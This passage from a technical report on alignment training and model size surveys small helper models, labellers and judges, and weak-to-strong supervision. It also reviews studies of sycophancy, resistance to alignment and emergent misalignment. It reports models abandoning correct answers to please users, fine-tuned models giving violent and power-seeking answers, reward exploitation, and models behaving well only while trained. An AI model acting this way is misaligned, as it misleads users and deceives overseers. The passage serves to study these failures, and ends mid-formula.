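| Llama 8B, harmlessness | 65.3 | 66.7 | 73.1 | 79.9 |
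| Qwen 14B, helpfulness | 61.5 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 14B, harmlessness | 61.0 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 74.8 |

The module takes much less compute than DPO, but it gave about a quarter of DPO's gain on helpfulness, and 18% and 66% of its gain on harmlessness. Adding the module after DPO gave the best scores but increases training compute. Each test used only 300 prompts, so a single difference of two or three points could be chance, although all eight differences favour the module. The comparison with SFT on summarisation was fairer to the module, which raised a lightly fine-tuned 8B model from 65.7 to 70.2, level with full SFT at 70.1.

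Enlarging the module helped little, with win rates growing by an average of only 2.4% for Llama and 2.1% for Qwen across modules from 0.5B to 8B. The team takes this as a reason to use small modules. A safeguard in the sampling software may contribute to the result. The software ignores the module when its probabilities differ from the large model's by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, so the module affects the output only where the two nearly agree.

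The module also has to run for every token the system serves, which adds an eighth to the compute of an 8B model. With the study's 169,000 preference pairs, this extra compute cancels out the reduction in compute relative to DPO after about 9.8 million responses (this report's calculation, assuming equal lengths). Both models must share a vocabulary, so they usually have to come from the same family.

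### Rewriting the finished answer

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the small model a larger role. The small model, also called Aligner, takes the user's question and the large model's complete answer, then writes a corrected answer. It first learns to copy answers unchanged, then trains on about 50,000 examples of corrections. Since it needs only text, it works with models whose parameters the developer can't access, and one trained Aligner can serve many of them.

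The team trained Aligners of three sizes and applied each to 11 models, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. The table shows the average improvement over the original answers.

| Aligner | Empathy in dialogue | Summarising dialogue | Harmlessness (BeaverTails) | Harmlessness (HarmfulQA) | Reliability (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 66.6% | 36.4% | 19.7% | 23.4% | 4.5% |
| 7B | 82.5% | 55.2% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 4.0% |
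| 13B | 85.6% | 59.8% | 24.5% | 27.4% | 6.0% |

The 2B Aligner achieved at least four-fifths of the 13B Aligner's gain in harmlessness, but only three-fifths of its gain in summarising dialogue. Size isn't the only difference between them, because the 2B version uses a Gemma base model and the others use Llama 2. Truthfulness depended more on the model being corrected than on which Aligner corrected it. All three Aligners made Alpaca-7B 10% to 17% more reliable and GPT-4 very slightly less reliable. A small model can evidently detect harmful answers from a much larger one, but it can do little to improve the larger model's factual accuracy.

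Ji and colleagues calculate that DPO on a 70B model takes 11.25 times the training resources of a 7B Aligner, and RLHF takes 22.5 times. Counting FLOP gives a similar factor for DPO, about 13. However, the corrections used to train the Aligner came from GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators. If a 70B model wrote all 50,000 corrections at 1,000 tokens each, generating them would take 7e18 FLOP, more than the 4.2e18 needed to train the 7B Aligner on them once.

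Serving also takes more compute, because the Aligner reads the draft and writes the answer again. A 7B Aligner adds 20% to the compute of a 70B model but triples that of a 7B model. The user has to wait for the whole draft before seeing the first word. *Stream Aligner* (2025) shortens this wait by correcting one sentence at a time.

When a small model writes the final answer, its own ability limits the system. The Residual Aligner team trained a 1B Aligner for comparison, and it lowered the 8B SFT model's win rate on helpfulness from 58.6 to 50.5. The training data partly explains the drop, because that Aligner learned from pairs of rejected and chosen responses, which are separate answers instead of edits. The result still shows that a small model that can rewrite everything can do damage that a small model choosing among the large model's own words mostly can't.

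### Steering with a tuned and an untuned model

Proxy-tuning combines three models in the same way as emulated fine-tuning, but as a practical substitute for tuning a large model. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) calculated how chat training changed the next-token scores of Llama-2 7B and added that change to the scores of the 70B base model. The developer fine-tunes only the 7B model, or downloads a tuned one.

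The team found that this method closes an average of 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and the 70B chat model over five tests. The base model is a very low starting point, because base models often fail to answer the question at all. Anyone with the 7B chat model could also serve it alone, using a twelfth of the compute. The last column of the table therefore measures the gap from the 7B chat model instead.

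| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed from 70B base (own arithmetic) | Gap closed from 7B chat (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| School mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | over 100% | no gap |
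| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | no gap |

On the toxicity test, the 7B chat model avoided toxic text as well as the 70B one. In mathematics, the directly tuned 70B model did far better than the proxy-tuned one. Proxy-tuning did best on open-ended TruthfulQA, where the proxy-tuned model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's parameters unchanged may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

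Programming was the clearest failure. A 7B model specialised in code solved 68.9% of problems on one benchmark and 53.6% on another. Using it to steer the 70B base model took twelve times the serving compute and gave 70.7% and 50.6%. A 70B model tuned directly on code reached 89.2% and 67.6%. According to the team, larger-scale general pretraining may add little once the small model has specialised.

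A weak model can help a large one if it has information the large model lacks. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on news articles retrieved for a set of questions about recent events. It answered only 37.2% correctly by itself, but using it to steer GPT-3.5 raised the larger model's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This was a favourable test, since the articles had been chosen to match the questions.

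### Small models as labellers

A labeller reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Unlike a steering module, it runs only before the large model is deployed. DPO takes 8 FLOP per policy parameter for each response token, and labelling takes 2 per labeller parameter. For a 14B policy, a 0.5B labeller therefore adds about 1% to the compute of DPO, a 7B labeller 12.5% and a 70B labeller 125%. Moving from 70B to 7B saves most of the labelling compute, so a much smaller labeller saves little more.

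Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested labellers at the bottom of this range. They trained models of 125M and 0.5B parameters on 30% of a set of human comparisons, had them label the other 70%, and used those labels to train policies of up to 14B. They weighted each comparison by the labeller's confidence,

2 × (σ(score difference) − 0.5),

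so a score difference of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10 and a difference of 2 gets 0.76.

The 0.5B labeller matched the human label on only 63% of Anthropic-HH comparisons. Even so, policies trained on its weighted labels scored higher than policies trained on human labels for the same comparisons. The lead shrank as the Qwen policies grew, from 9.9 points at 1.5B to 7.3 at 3B, 4.1 at 7B and 1.8 at 14B. On summarisation, the lead also shrank with policy size, both for Qwen and for the older OPT family. The OPT policies did not show this trend on dialogue.

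These results are hard to interpret because of how they were measured. Each policy's score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rates its response above that of the SFT model it started from. Afzali and colleagues trained a different SFT model for each set of labels, using the responses those labels marked as better, so a policy could score higher because it started from a worse model. They also ran each experiment only once. A more modest reading is that labels from a very small model can be good enough for DPO, particularly if the developer discounts the uncertain ones.

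A small model does much worse if the developer only prompts it to act as a judge. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 judges on pairs from 17 public datasets, using each dataset's labels as the reference. The table shows the Qwen3.5 judges, three of which the team also fine-tuned on about 35,000 labelled pairs.

| Judge (total parameters) | Accuracy when prompted | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
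|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 47.9% | – |
| 2B | 59.3% | – |
| 4B | 63.8% | 72.9% |
| 9B | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| 27B | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 122B | 69.0% | – |
| 397B | 69.1% | – |

The judges' accuracy rose quickly with model size up to 27B and then levelled off, though the team had used the 27B judge to screen the pairs, which may favour that judge. The largest judge in the study, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, reached 72.7%, slightly below the fine-tuned 4B judge. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between the 4B and 27B judges from 7.0 points to 2.7.

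The two smallest judges chose mostly by the order of the responses. When Cao and colleagues asked which of two responses had more of some quality, such as clarity, the judges chose the second about 80% of the time, even after the team swapped the two. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) likewise found that larger judges were generally more accurate and less sensitive to order. The labellers that Afzali and colleagues trained avoid this problem because they score each response separately.

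Fine-tuning probably helps small judges so much because judges differ mainly in how they weigh different qualities. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed 86% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. They agreed far less often about factual accuracy (64%) than about harmfulness (92%). A few thousand labels can teach a small judge how much weight to give brevity or caution, but they can't supply the facts it needs to check an answer.

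Collecting more verdicts from the same judge is a poor substitute for choosing a suitable one. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), judges that agreed well with people needed no more than 25 verdicts to settle nearly every comparison in which people clearly preferred one of two AI systems. With the other judges, a quarter or more of the comparisons never settled. The study did not compare judges by size, but it recommends checking a judge against a small set of human labels, and this advice applies especially to small judges.

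### Choosing training data

A selector chooses which examples from a large pool to train the large model on. Many methods use gradients, which show the direction an example would push the model's parameters. An example scores well if it would push the parameters in the same direction as a few examples of the desired behaviour.

Scoring an example by its gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, as much compute as training on it. A 70B model that scored the whole pool and then trained on the best 10% would use 1.1 times the compute of training once on everything, so this method saves compute only with a smaller selector. A 7B selector lowers the total to 0.2 times, and a 0.5B selector to 0.11 times.

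In *SPICE* (2026), selector models with 0.5B and 7B parameters chose 10% of the data for fine-tuning models of 70B and above, and the results matched or beat LoRA training on the full dataset. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), 135M-parameter selectors matched or beat random selection on every target task and sometimes beat a 7B selector.

The selector's relation to the large model seems to matter more than its size. In *SPICE*, Llama 2 7B was a worse selector for Qwen2 7B than Qwen2 7B itself. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) builds the selector by compressing the target model, then adjusting the result to preserve the target's scoring of data. A 1.5B selector made this way from Qwen3-4B chose better data than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B. The method reduces selection overhead less than a tiny selector would.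 For Llama 3.2, it cut the overhead by somewhat more than half compared with using the full 3B model.

A developer can also fine-tune a small model on several candidate subsets of the data and keep the subset that works best. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether the results carry over from a 1.5B model to a 7B model. The subset rankings at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.82, which is high enough to discard poor subsets but not to identify the best one reliably. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which selected pretraining data for a 760M model, found that selectors of every size tested beat random selection by a wide margin. The benefit began to fall only when the selector's training compute dropped to a quarter of the 760M model's.

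Most of this evidence concerns knowledge, mathematics and general instructions. A selector that works for mathematics may not pick out the examples that teach a model to be honest. A developer would need examples of honest behaviour to test the selector.

### Supervising a more capable model

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation examines the difference in ability between a small helper model and the large model it supervises. Researchers study this mainly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and having a small model supervise a large one lets researchers experiment with a similar situation today. The experiments also bear on compute, since they measure what a developer loses by using a helper that is less capable at the task than the model it trains.

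*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the standard setup, which comes from Burns and colleagues (2023), to reward models. A weak supervisor learns from true labels and then labels new data. A strong student trains on those labels. For comparison, a "ceiling" model of the student's size trains on true labels. The share of the performance gap recovered is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

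If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor would recover none of it. The last column of the proxy-tuning table uses the same calculation, with the 7B chat model as the supervisor.

A student can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes have no pattern. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of comparisons at random, most labels for every kind of comparison are still right, so a student that learns the general pattern could become almost perfect. If the supervisor instead always prefers the longer response, and the longer response is better 70% of the time, its accuracy is the same, but a student that fits these labels well learns to prefer length and also stops at 70%. Small reward models tend to rely on length and style, so preference data may be a harder case for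 weak supervision than tasks with clear answers.

Later experiments have tried to use the weak model more effectively. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) also trained the student on the weak model's failed attempts at interactive tasks. Students consistently did better than their supervisors and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance, although on one task a student exceeded the ceiling. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compared the weak model before and after alignment, as proxy-tuning does, but used the difference to generate better training responses. The strong model then learned from these through SFT and DPO, so the weak model isn't needed when the system answers users.

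Alignment requires more than high recovery on familiar data. A student trained on preferences from one source will receive requests from others, and a mistake inherited from the supervisor may appear only on those requests. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* therefore tests reward models under a shift in preferences.

### How small a helper can be

A small model can support a much larger one when the large model does the work that needs knowledge. Selectors with less than a hundredth of the large model's parameters worked well because they only selected the large model's input. The Residual Aligner likewise left the wording to the large model. Small models did worst when they had to supply the content themselves, as in rewriting an 8B model's answers or checking facts in GPT-4's output.

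How small a helper model can be also depends on how its mistakes affect training. One badly chosen example among thousands does little harm, and confidence weights reduce the effect of doubtful labels. A reward model's mistakes are more dangerous because training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, which is why some developers use a judge larger than the policy. The success of a 0.5B selector or labeller therefore does not show that a 0.5B reward model would work.

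For many alignment goals, a developer should first try training a small helper, preferably from the large model's family, on the intended task. Training a 4B judge on its task helped more than replacing it with a 27B judge that lacked the training, and the 4B judge took less compute to run. As with reward models, the most likely exception is fact-checking, which may need a larger helper. A helper that runs on every request uses more compute as usage grows, so for a popular service, training the large model directly may take less compute.

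## Model size and unwanted behaviour after alignment training

A policy can win more comparisons and still behave worse in ways that the judges overlook. For example, if labelers prefer responses that agree with them, training on their choices can teach a policy to agree with false claims. A larger policy might learn such behaviour more readily, or its broader knowledge might help prevent it. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model therefore needs to know how unwanted behaviour changes with size when the training stays the same.

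### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer a user seems to want, even when that answer is wrong. In an early study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) found more sycophancy in larger models, up to 52B parameters. They also found that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) recount both findings in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*.

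Wei and colleagues ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models. Each prompt describes a user's views, then asks for the model's opinion on a question that has no correct answer, such as a political one. Answers that matched the user's view became 19.8% more common from 8B to 62B, and another 10.0% more common from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, made such answers 26.0% more common at 8B. The team suggests that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. This may explain part of the increase with size, because a model has to work that out before it can flatter the user.

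The tuned models with more than 8B parameters rejected nearly all of 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the prompt gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct.

Further fine-tuning on synthetic examples, in which the user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true, reduced agreement on the opinion questions by 4.7% to 10.0%. It also brought the larger models close to perfect accuracy on the sums, but the 8B model began to agree with every false sum. The team had removed claims that each model couldn't already judge correctly, but the 8B model may have guessed the answers to those that remained. The extra training took about 21 chip-hours at 8B, 96 at 62B and 3,072 at 540B (own arithmetic). On the sums, the correction therefore needed a model larger than 8B, but going beyond 62B brought no clear benefit.

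In most later tests, larger models resisted user pressure better. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In the debate test, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user kept disagreeing. In the other two tests, it had to challenge a stereotype or a false premise hidden in the user's question while the user argued for it. GPT-4o judged when the model gave way. The table shows roughly how many turns each model lasted before giving way, with the base model first and the tuned model second where the team tested both.

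| Model | Debate (tuned only) | Stereotypes (base / tuned) | False premises (base / tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 1.33 / 0.72 | 1.65 / 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.41 / 1.14 | 2.12 / 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.77 / 1.32 | 2.15 / 2.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.44 | 1.53 / 0.85 | 1.59 / 1.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.85 | 1.99 / 1.39 | 2.40 / 1.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 1.17 / 2.36 | 1.51 / 1.86 |

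Within each model family, larger models resisted longer on every test. The gain was much bigger in debates, where the prompt specified what to defend, than on stereotypes, where the model had to identify the problem without being told. Debate scores therefore partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

Alignment training also did less damage to the larger models' consistency in debates. When the base Llama 8B defended its position in the first turn, it did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 45% for the tuned version. For Qwen 7B, the rate fell from 71% to 15%. It fell by only one or two points for Qwen 14B and Llama 70B, and rose from 89% to 100% for Qwen 72B. The base models needed a special prompt with example conversations, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of training.

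Changing the prompt gave a small model much of the same benefit without any training. When Hong and colleagues told Qwen 7B to answer as a person called Andrew, it kept its position in debates for 4.02 turns instead of 0.83. With an added instruction not to be sycophantic, it lasted 1.51 turns on stereotypes, longer than the 72B model did with the ordinary prompt. The same instructions raised the 72B model to 2.14 turns.

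Questions with a single correct answer allow a stricter test, because the researcher can check what the model answers when nobody offers an opinion. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models about 42,000 such questions, with and without a user's suggestion. Their sycophancy rate is

correct answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion / all answers that were correct without a suggestion.

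This rate fell as models grew. Larger models were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user had endorsed it. But they were no better at correcting their own wrong answer after a user suggested a different wrong one. All 14 models still followed users to some extent, and the wording of the suggestion mattered greatly. Writing "we think the answer is" before a wrong answer lowered average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%.

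The InstructGPT and emulated fine-tuning results also favour larger models when the developer can state the desired behaviour clearly and the base model's knowledge helps produce it. However, the larger InstructGPT models followed harmful instructions more closely.

### Size or training recipe

The older and newer findings on sycophancy differ in more than model size. The PaLM tests asked about matters of opinion, which have no correct answer, and used models tuned with an older method. Wei and colleagues noticed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests of ChatGPT and Bard, and thought additional training data or hidden instructions might explain this.

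In the table above, the tuned 9B Gemma model resisted stereotypes for longer than the tuned 70B Llama and 72B Qwen models. Alignment training increased Gemma's resistance on this test but reduced that of every Qwen and Llama model. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much social cues change a model's answers, found that a 70B Llama model was the least sensitive on average. But models between 7B and 14B differed widely, so the study warns against judging robustness by size.

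*Perturbation Probing* (2026) compares five Qwen models from three generations. Within a generation, the larger model was more resistant to sycophancy. The paper's measure of resistance rose from 2.59 at 2B to 6.42 at 4B in Qwen3.5, and from 13.72 at 7B to 19.34 at 14B in Qwen2.5. But a change of generation could matter as much as doubling the model's size. The 4B Qwen3 model scored 13.09, about twice as high as the newer 4B Qwen3.5 model and almost as high as the 7B Qwen2.5 model.

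The amount of preference training matters too. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophancy grew with the number of preference pairs used for DPO, following a power law similar to the one for learning the preferences. It took at least 75,000 pairs to produce as much sycophancy as the full dataset, and discarding over 70% of that dataset made no difference to sycophancy. A developer who uses more preference data to make up for a small model may therefore increase sycophancy, at least until the effect levels off, and mild filtering is unlikely to remove it.

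Studies of models that also process images disagree on whether sycophancy rises or falls with model size. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size, though its statistics imply that it tested only six small models. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that sycophancy mostly rose with size, while deference to authority mostly fell. It counts some logically inconsistent answers as sycophancy, and it notes that the trap questions may simply have confused the models.

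### Resistance to alignment

Alignment also has to survive later fine-tuning by customers or anyone who downloads the model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity.

They treat a language model as a compressor. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text better therefore also trains it to compress it into fewer bits.

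A model with limited capacity has to compress its pretraining text and its alignment examples together. Pretraining text makes up nearly all of the data, so the best overall compression favours it. If a developer then adds a small third dataset, compression of each of the first two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size, according to a theorem by Ji and colleagues. In a hypothetical case with a trillion tokens of pretraining text and 10 million tokens of alignment examples, the alignment behaviour would deteriorate about 100,000 times as fast as the behaviour learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

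The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The rate in the theorem depends on the relative sizes of the datasets, and model size enters only through an assumption that larger models can represent longer patterns. The claim that larger models are more elastic therefore rests mainly on experiments.

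In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama models of 7B, 8B and 13B and saved each one at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' responses, and vice versa. Training a later version on earlier responses, which undoes fine-tuning, gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. However, the two directions use different text, so some of the difference could arise because the earlier responses are easier to predict. The gap also did not grow consistently with size, and was larger for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B in only four of nine cases (own comparison).

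The second experiment tested how quickly training on bad examples reverses training on good ones. The team fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples improved more at first, but once trained on the bad ones, they got worse faster and ended up worse overall.

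Ji and colleagues repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. More pretraining had the same effect in copies of TinyLlama, a model of about 1B parameters, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Elasticity would explain both results, but other explanations are possible. Larger models may learn faster from any examples, good or bad. The TinyLlama result also resembles the catastrophic overtraining that Springer and colleagues found in a 1B model trained on a similar amount of text.

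The team left it to future work to measure how strong the size effect is, and tests on models up to 7B provide little evidence about the largest models. A developer who releases a model for others to fine-tune should still not assume that a larger one will keep its safety training for longer. They can check with a short test on a few hundred harmful examples, which takes very little compute compared with the original alignment run.

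### Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Training a model on one kind of bad example can also make it behave badly in other areas. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o began to give violent and power-seeking answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Developers rarely train on such data deliberately, but other experiments have produced the effect by rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and ordinary reinforcement learning can also reward this.

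*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) makes the widest comparison of sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4B to 671B parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a control version of each on secure code. Every model then completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored than the secure version in each of two runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

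| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3, 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-Base, 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models, from 4B to 120B, showed no significant effect. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the effect correlated with model size at 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect becomes consistent only above 200B parameters, because only the tuned DeepSeek and the 235B Qwen model showed it in both runs. That threshold depends heavily on the definition of consistency. The 70B Llama model had a larger average drop than the 235B Qwen model (1.5 points against 1.1), but the drop was not significant in one of its two runs.

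Size also cannot explain the difference between the two DeepSeek models, because they have the same number of parameters. The version that had already gone through alignment training dropped about twice as far as the base version. Schreiber and Goldstein found more generally that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, even after accounting for size.

After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. The 200B threshold therefore applies at most to code. The subject of the advice can also change the rate. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical advice, 27.3% after sports advice and 34.5% after financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues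 in which about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned after medical training, compared with 0% to 9% of the 8B model's. They also cite Dickson and colleagues (2025), who found a weak tendency for larger models to be less affected between 1B and 32B.

The form of the training data may explain some of these differences. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. In models of 14B to 32B, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. They also measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the base model's internal representations, and found that trained models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts. Ordinary questions look more like requests for advice than like code. Training on insecure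 code may therefore affect answers to ordinary questions only in models that generalise further, which would help explain why size mattered more clearly in the code experiment.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how researchers test for it. In the original GPT-4o study, the rate was about 20% on eight questions chosen to illustrate the effect, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that many tests confuse misalignment with lost ability. This can distort comparisons between model sizes, because fine-tuning can damage other abilities more in small models. The team compared eight open models on eight separate behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. A single rate for each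 size may therefore hide the change a developer cares about most.

Closed models add further uncertainty because their developers seldom publish parameter counts. The correlation across 13 models relies on an outside estimate of 200B parameters for GPT-4o. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares full, mini and nano versions of a model, labels that rank the versions by size but don't give their parameter counts. The mini version became the most harmful after training on insecure code. The paper's results suggest that size affects both how misaligned a model becomes and how well later training repairs it.

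Stopping training early prevented much of the misalignment in the code experiment. The tuned DeepSeek model had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it became misaligned. Across all the runs where misalignment appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared after models had learned an average of 39% of the task, so stopping early meant leaving most of the task unlearned.

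Monitoring a run this way takes extra compute, which grows with model size. Eight checkpoints with 720 completions each come to 5,760 completions. If these were as long as the training examples, generating them would take a little over a third as much compute as the training run, and a control model trained on harmless data would double the total (own arithmetic). That total is still tiny compared with pretraining, and monitoring is a more reliable safeguard than choosing a model below a supposed size threshold.

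### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that makes the same mistake every time needs a different remedy from one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by asking a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias² of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula that works on probabilities.

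Error incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance (variance / error). It can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a larger model cuts bias² from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its error falls from 8 to 3, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32B parameters on MMLU, ranking the questions by difficulty according to how long the 32B model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate for all questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. The smaller Qwen3 models learned partly by distillation from larger ones, so the comparison doesn't completely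 isolate the effect of size.

The result was clearer in a more controlled experiment, in which the team trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were less consistent but similarly accurate. This held for the Qwen3 models and for larger commercial ones. Using a larger model is therefore unlikely to make failures on long, difficult tasks predictable.

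Averaging several answers from a smaller model is an alternative to using a larger one. It divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. Four responses from an 8B model take about as much compute as one of the same length from a 32B model. In the invented example above, averaging four of the smaller model's answers would reduce its error from 8 to 5, still more than the larger model's 3. But if the smaller model's error had been a bias² of 1 and a variance of 7, averaging would reduce it to 2.75. Repeated sampling can therefore replace a larger model when the smaller one is usually right but inconsistent. It is much less useful for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

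Most of these tests had clear correct answers, so they provide little evidence about errors that come from the training objective. Hägele and colleagues point out that some bias arises because the objective differs from what the developers intended, and they expect this bias to make up most of the error as models become more capable and other errors shrink. In RLHF, a reward model that scores flattery too highly creates this kind of bias. Neither averaging more answers nor using a larger policy removes it, so the developer would do better to use the compute to correct the reward.

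## What experiments on small models show about large ones

Researchers who study alignment fine-tuning also have to choose a model size, because one run on a large model uses as much compute as many runs on small ones. The choice matters to developers too, who often test a training method on small models before applying it to the model they intend to release.

### The argument for large models

Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that researchers work on models that could outperform some people at a task but don't yet. Her example is GPT-3, the 175B base model for InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned a lot about illnesses and remedies and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate a random internet user. The research problem is to get the best advice the model can give when the people training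 it know less about the subject than the model has learned.

Cotra recommends fine-tuning an existing model with well over a billion parameters, "the larger the better", because a larger model is more likely to outperform people at a difficult task. She excludes projects that make the model larger, so the researcher pays only for fine-tuning.

Cotra's other main reason is to practice supervising models more capable than people. She wants researchers to meet the serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. One such problem is a model that behaves well in training only because it is being trained. She expects early signs of this in large models to be more informative than imitations of it in games and simple simulated worlds.

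One commenter objected that the post overlooks toy models, which are small systems built to reproduce a phenomenon, and gives little argument for why work on large models would be more valuable. Weak-to-strong experiments partly support the objection, because researchers can use two small models to study how a less capable model supervises a more capable one. Cotra's argument is stronger for behaviour that depends on abilities small models lack.

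### What the compute for one large run buys

Fine-tuning compute on the same data is proportional to the number of parameters, so one 70B run takes as much compute as 70 runs of a 1B model. If each run also includes pretraining the model on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio rises to 4,900.

Repeated runs matter because the same method gives different results with different random seeds, which set the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1B-parameter model three times on each of 25 text collections. For some collections, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests.

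If a researcher runs each of two methods n times, and single runs have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s × √(2/n).

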